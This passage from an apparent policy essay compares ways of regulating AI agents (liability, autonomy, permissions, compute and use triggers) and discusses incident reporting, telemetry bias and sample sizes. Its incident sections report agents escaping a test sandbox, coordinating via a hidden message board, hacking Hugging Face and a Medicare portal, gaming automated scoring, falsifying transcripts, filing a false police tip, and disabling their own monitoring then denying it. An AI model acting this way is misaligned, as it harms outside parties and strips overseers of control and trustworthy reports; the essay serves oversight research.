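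Developers are hard to hold liable partly because they usually have no direct dealings with the victim. The customer who lost the place in the fitness class had no contract with the model's developer, and US courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or other special relationship. Even where a claim is possible, it may not be worth bringing. A lost place in a class might justify a $30 refund, and no lawyer would examine an agent's logs for that. A developer whose agents caused a million such losses could therefore pay almost none of the $30 million it might owe in theory.

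In late September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Easier claims would help people with large losses, but when many people each lose a small amount, they need a regulator that can act for all of them or a lawsuit that combines their claims.

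### Speed, burden, coverage and information

| | Use | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule takes effect | Before sale, though the EU's main duties start only in December 2027 | During development and at release | Usually after harm |
| Who bears the burden | Providers and deployers of systems for listed uses | A few large companies | Anyone whose agent breaks the law or causes harm |
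| What it tends to miss | General-purpose agents and unlisted uses | Small developers and deployers' choices | Harm that nobody can trace, prove or pay for |
| What regulators learn | How listed systems work and what they did | Severe risks and incidents, including inside companies | Detailed facts about a few disputes |

The differences matter most when victims can't protect themselves. Job applicants seldom learn why an employer rejected them, so they rarely sue, and a law that relies on complaints would miss most unfair decisions. A use-based duty to test a recruitment agent beforehand suits that problem well. A company that loses £50,000 to a supplier's faulty agent knows about the loss, can identify the supplier and can afford a lawyer. Liability may be enough there, and licensing every purchasing agent would be an expensive way to prevent the same loss. Neither liability nor a list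 of approved uses would help much against an attack that could kill thousands of people, because no company could pay the compensation and the attacker would ignore the list. Rules for the developer have the best chance of preventing such an attack.

These rules also differ in the quality of the information they produce. Developers write their own risk assessments and can describe their models favourably. In a lawsuit, a court can force a company to hand over internal messages and test results that it would never have published, but most cases settle, often on confidential terms. The AI Act specifies what documents about high-risk systems must contain, so these should be easier to compare, but they will not cover agents that providers have classified as low-risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of those classifications.

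Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI combines several of these approaches with direct limits on agents. It recommends that organisations choose suitable uses for agents and restrict the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data. It also advises them to decide who is accountable, set points at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor their agents, and tell users what the agents can do. An organisation can apply all of these measures to a single agent without first classifying it.

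The framework is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and those most likely to follow it may be the ones that were already careful. It could still gain some legal force indirectly. If an agent caused harm and its deployer had neither limited its access nor set approval points, a court could treat the framework as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

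## Evidence for choosing between targets

The hypothetical comparison of triggers A and B relied on knowing how many dangerous and harmless agents each trigger would flag. Nobody has these counts for real agents. To show that permissions are a better target than autonomy, a researcher would need these counts for both properties, from the same agents over the same period.

Even then, the counts would show only which property predicts harm. Agents with payment tools may well cause most financial losses, but a rule about payment tools reduces those losses only if companies comply and the required limits work. To learn whether a rule prevents harm, somebody has to change the property and measure whether harm falls.

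### Incident reports

An incident report can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happened, but not how many agents with the same properties worked all year without trouble. Harms that are easy to notice, such as missing money, are also more likely to be reported than harms people may never discover, such as an unfair rejection by a recruitment agent.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes don't collect enough information to explain what agents do. It divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as a prompt injection; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. The paper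 separates what a report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and provide on request, so the first report can be short.

Suppose an agent buys the wrong thing. The log might show that a web page contained a hidden instruction, and the tool information might show that the payment function did not require approval. A report containing only "the agent made an unauthorised purchase" would fit a rule about autonomy, permissions or behaviour equally well. Each report should also record the agent's approval settings, permissions and model, and roughly how many similar runs the company had that month, to help regulators choose between these targets.

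*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists open research questions, including which incidents companies must report, how much they should say at each stage, and how to balance fixed categories with free text. Fixed categories let a regulator count incidents and look for patterns across them. Free text is better for reconstructing a single event, and it can describe new kinds of incident, such as agents setting up their own message board, which forms written before this summer probably had no category for.

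### What companies disclose

Companies' publications cover more agents than incident reports do, but they describe the agents' features more fully than their results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collected information on 30 widely used agents in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23. A researcher could use the index to sort agents by autonomy, but could not check whether the more autonomous ones had worse results.

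The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how hard it looks and how willing it is to publish. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under that framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to find or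 disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

This series doesn't show that OpenAI's agents were getting worse that autumn, or that they behave worse than the agents of a company that has published nothing. Later counts will also be hard to compare with earlier ones. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now examines its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, so it should find more incidents even if the true number stays the same.

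Outsiders can find some of what companies miss. The research lab Transluce found agents using US government websites in unintended ways and sometimes breaking the sites' rules. But it could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). An incident without a known operator can't count as evidence for or against any trigger, because nobody can look up the agent's permissions or its model.

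### Telemetry can point the wrong way

Telemetry supplies what incident reports lack, a record of the runs in which nothing happened. But deployers don't choose an agent's settings at random. They tend to leave an agent alone on easy work and watch it on hard work, which can make supervision look dangerous. In this invented example, leaving an agent unattended doubles the risk on both kinds of task:

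| | Unattended runs | Supervised runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 18 incidents in 9,000 | 1 incident in 1,000 |
| Hard tasks | 20 incidents in 1,000 | 90 incidents in 9,000 |
| All tasks | 38 incidents in 10,000 | 91 incidents in 10,000 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that supervised agents cause more than twice as many incidents. Sorting the runs by difficulty corrects the error here, but a company's records may not include difficulty or the other factors that led people to supervise some runs and not others.

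### Tests and experiments

In a laboratory test, the tester sets the conditions and can count every run. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this set-up probably lies between 11 and 35 per cent.

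TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that a review of Anthropic's own hacking tests found three incidents, spanning six of 141,006 runs. The rate in AISI's test was nearly 5,000 times as high, although both included Mythos 5. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's agents got it through a misconfiguration. The two organisations also counted different things, since AISI included any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, while Anthropic's three incidents were all break-ins. The comparison suggests that access matters a great deal, but the tests differ in too many other ways to show how much.

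A controlled experiment can show what a property causes by assigning that property at random, as Vaid did by planting accepted cheats. Test awareness can distort laboratory results too, though, and the experiment differs from real work. An agent that copies a cheat on a short programming problem may behave differently with a customer's accounts.

### Four incidents from 2026

The best-documented incident began inside OpenAI. In July, the company was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had turned off its production safeguards and supposedly cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In May, agents had started to leave one another messages through an internal service for installing software. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were doing this, but the staff on call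 advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, other staff took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. Evaluations resumed two days later.

From 8 July, agents again found a way to communicate and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

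OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it, and they tried hard to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so even a complete log would have been false in places.

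METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how training had led to the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A regulator choosing between targets would want answers to all three. METR acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong suggested making investigations compulsory above a set severity, with access like that of the US board that investigates air accidents. That would be better for serious cases, because an investigator who doesn't need another invitation can choose which questions to investigate.

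The Medicare incident happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but took far longer to emerge. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, without the safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and staff there first noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email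 arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip had been marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called it unacceptable that the tip took two months to detect and report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, but one of its four categories of cases is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers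 the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal and the behaviour to be much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI didn't rank it among its most severe incidents. The incident seems to have harmed no one outside the company. But weaker monitoring makes later incidents harder to detect, including those that a regulator would count in its statistics.

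### Which triggers would have applied

The table shows whether each trigger would have put the company under a duty before the incident. The entries are judgements based on public accounts, and several are uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' training compute or the full configuration of their agents.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip | Monitoring |
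|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acts without approval of each important step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Compute: training above the EU threshold | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Capability: has shown dangerous hacking ability in a test | Unclear, as the attack happened during such a test | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| Permissions: has granted access to live outside systems or safety controls | No, as the agents were meant to be offline | Probably | Yes | Probably |
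| Behaviour: has already worked around limits | Yes, from May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Interaction: shares a channel with other agents | Only once staff had found the message board | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Use: appears on the EU's high-risk list | No | No | No | No |
| Developer: is a large frontier company's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome: causes harm or breaks the law | General law only | General law only | General law only | Perhaps none |

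The developer trigger covers all four incidents, but so would a duty on companies based in San Francisco, because all four come from two large companies there that publish at least some of their failures. A small company whose agent did the same thing might never have noticed. An autonomy trigger does almost as well, but it would also have covered an enormous number of uneventful runs, possibly most of the billions that OpenAI reviewed. The table omits those runs, so it can't be used to rank the triggers. The scores also depend on which incidents were chosen. Four cases of wasted money at travel companies would have favoured a permissions trigger and made the developer trigger look useless.

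A few chosen cases can still show what a rule misses. One break-in by agents that were meant to be offline shows that a rule based only on granted permissions will miss some serious incidents. A rule based on effective authority would have done better if someone had looked for unintended routes to the internet. The high-risk list, which omits internal AI research, covered none of the four cases.

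A law can also cover a developer without preventing incidents. California's law already applied to OpenAI in July, and OpenAI's staff had seen the message board 11 days before the agents started another. They had no rule requiring them to stop after such a discovery. The law's definition of a critical safety incident might not have helped either, because it mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic outcome. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The monitoring incident may come closest to that description, although it hurt nobody. The breach of a national health portal probably falls outside the definition.

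OpenAI argues in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. This claim about prevention is easier to check. An independent tester could replay the agents' recorded actions through those guardrails, along with a large sample of ordinary runs to count false alarms.

### Whether EU law reaches these tests

The Hugging Face attack, at least, happened in a test before release, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the companies' testing. The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their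 models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December.

The companies' best argument is the wording of the exclusion, which is close to OpenAI's description of the model that did most of the hacking as a prototype it never intended to release. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did act on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an escape from a sandbox. The Commission has a better case where the model was already on sale, because the developer's duties to manage systemic risk and report serious incidents then apply. Using a system for one's own purposes, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents, can also count as putting it into service, but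 only if the use is in the EU.

Other laws still apply despite the exclusion, so a prosecutor could use those against hacking. But if the companies' reading is right, none of the triggers in the table would matter for pre-release tests under the AI Act, however well they predict harm. Lawmakers could fix this, without regulating ordinary research, by ending the exclusion when an agent under test affects somebody outside the company.

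### How many runs are enough

The 3/*n* limit for clean records applies to incidents too. If the true incident rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company that reports 1,000 clean runs has therefore shown only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean runs.

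Comparing two groups takes more data. A common formula for the number of runs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates. The figure 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Suppose that removing human approval raises the rate from 1 to 2 incidents per 10,000 runs. Detecting the rise would take about 235,000 runs in each group, which would produce only about 24 incidents in one and 47 in the other.

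A large developer might have 470,000 realistic runs, but no university or regulator is likely to. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic completed one suitable run a day, the company could collect that many in 16 days.

Detecting a change in a more frequent event takes far fewer runs. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 runs in each group, and detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200. Researchers can therefore study common precursors of harm, such as an agent trying a password it wasn't given, when the harm itself is too rare to study. Such a study is useful only if agents that show the precursor more often also cause more harm, which somebody has to check separately.

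All these figures assume that runs are independent, but the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were far from independent. When runs come in groups of *m* that influence one another, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how alike the runs within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 100 agents to a group and an *r* of only 0.05, the factor is almost 6, so the required number rises from 235,000 runs to about 1.4 million. TechSpot's figures have the same problem on a small scale, since a researcher could count three incidents or six. Even if the three are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs.

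### Varying one property at a time

The most direct way to compare targets is to keep the same model and tasks and change one setting. A tester might run an office agent in four versions: with narrow or broad permissions, and with or without a person who approves important steps. The tester would assign tasks to the versions at random, and reviewers who didn't know the version would judge the results. Suppose the agents caused simulated damage in these shares of runs:

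| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Broad permissions | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |

In these invented results, broad permissions add 7 percentage points when approval is required and 17 when it isn't. Removing approval adds 1 point when permissions are narrow and 11 when they are broad. Permissions would therefore be the better single target, but the best trigger might be the combination of broad permissions and no approval. The tester could then run a more capable model in the same four versions. If its results were similar, a capability threshold would add little for this kind of harm.

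Such an experiment can give a trivial answer, because an agent without a payment tool can't misuse one. The tester should therefore count harm by every route, such as an agent emailing a colleague to make the payment. The tester should also measure how much useful work each version completes, because an agent that does nothing would look perfectly safe if only harm were counted. The person who approves steps should be as busy and bored as approvers are in ordinary use, since people who know they are in a safety study may read requests more carefully than usual.

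### Phasing in a rule

An experiment on agents can't show how companies will respond to a law. To find out, a regulator could introduce a duty in stages. For a duty to give agents only the privileges they need, it could randomly divide 60 deployers into three groups of 20, which would come under the duty in January, April and July. Between April and July, it could compare the 40 firms that have the duty with the 20 that don't. If a developer released a better model in May, the release would affect firms in all three groups, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison.

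All the firms would need to count incidents in the same way from the start. Otherwise, firms under the duty might look harder for incidents and report more of them, so a rule that worked would seem to have increased incidents. The regulator would also have only 60 firms to compare, even if they recorded millions of runs, so it could detect only a large effect.

Lawmakers already phase in rules for practical reasons, and choosing the order by lot would cost nothing extra, though some firms would complain that their rivals had three more months without the cost of complying. The AI Act's high-risk duties start eight months earlier for listed uses than for products. Comparing those two groups will be less informative than comparing groups chosen by lot, because listed uses such as recruitment differ from products such as medical devices in many other ways.

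Compute thresholds are much harder to study this way. Only a few companies train models near the threshold, and they know in advance which side their models will fall on.

### Near misses and uneventful runs

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To provide evidence for choosing between targets, companies should also log near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a database and failed because it had no permission. US aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and can't show how often a problem occurs. A system for agents could give a better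 estimate of that frequency, because software can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

A regulator could match each near miss with four uneventful runs from the same company, week and kind of task, and compare their properties. Suppose 60 of 100 near misses involved an agent with write access to live systems, compared with 80 of 400 uneventful runs. The odds of write access are 60 to 40 among the near misses and 80 to 320 among the uneventful runs, a ratio of 6. If the same calculation for unattended operation gave a ratio of 1.5, write access would be the better predictor of near misses. The regulator would need full records of only these 500 runs. Medical researchers have long used the same method to study rare diseases.

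The matching removes some misleading differences but not all. A company might also classify fewer events as near misses if a high count brought more inspections, so the regulator should keep this register separate from penalties and check a random sample of runs itself.

### Results that should change a regulator's mind

A regulator should state beforehand which results would lead it to drop a target, because almost any result can look like support afterwards.

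| Target | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | With the same model and permissions, human approval or monitoring reduces harm | Overseers approve dangerous steps anyway, or harm falls only because agents do less work |
| Compute and capability | With the same tools, models above the threshold cause more severe harm | Smaller models with good scaffolds do as much damage |
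| Permissions | Narrower access reduces total harm | Agents cause as much harm by other routes, or people routinely approve exceptions |
| Behavioural tendencies | Models that break rules more often in tests also do so more often in use | The ranking of models changes between tests and use |
| Identity and interaction | Identifiers help investigators stop harm sooner, and group tests predict incidents that tests of single agents miss | Most harmful agents have no identifier, or tests of single agents predict just as well |
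| Use | Listed uses produce more harm per run than unlisted ones | Most serious harm comes from ordinary errands |
| Developer | Covered companies find and fix faults sooner than similar companies outside the law | Most serious harm comes from companies below the threshold |
| Outcome | Firms that face more liability adopt better safeguards and cause less harm | Victims can't trace the harm, or firms respond by investigating less |

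Several of these results could differ by type of harm. For example, an agent's permissions might best predict wasted money, while its capability might best predict break-ins. A regulator that added all incidents together would mostly measure the common, minor ones and might choose a target that does nothing to prevent the most serious ones.

Frequency data may never be enough for the rarest and most severe harms. A regulator can't wait for dozens of attacks on power grids, and near misses in customer service are weak evidence about such attacks. It has to rely on tests of whether agents can carry out each step of an attack and on experiments that show which safeguard stops them. These can't establish how often such an attack would happen, but they can show that removing one permission blocks every known route, or that a monitor misses one attempt in five. A regulator can act on either result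 before an attack happens.
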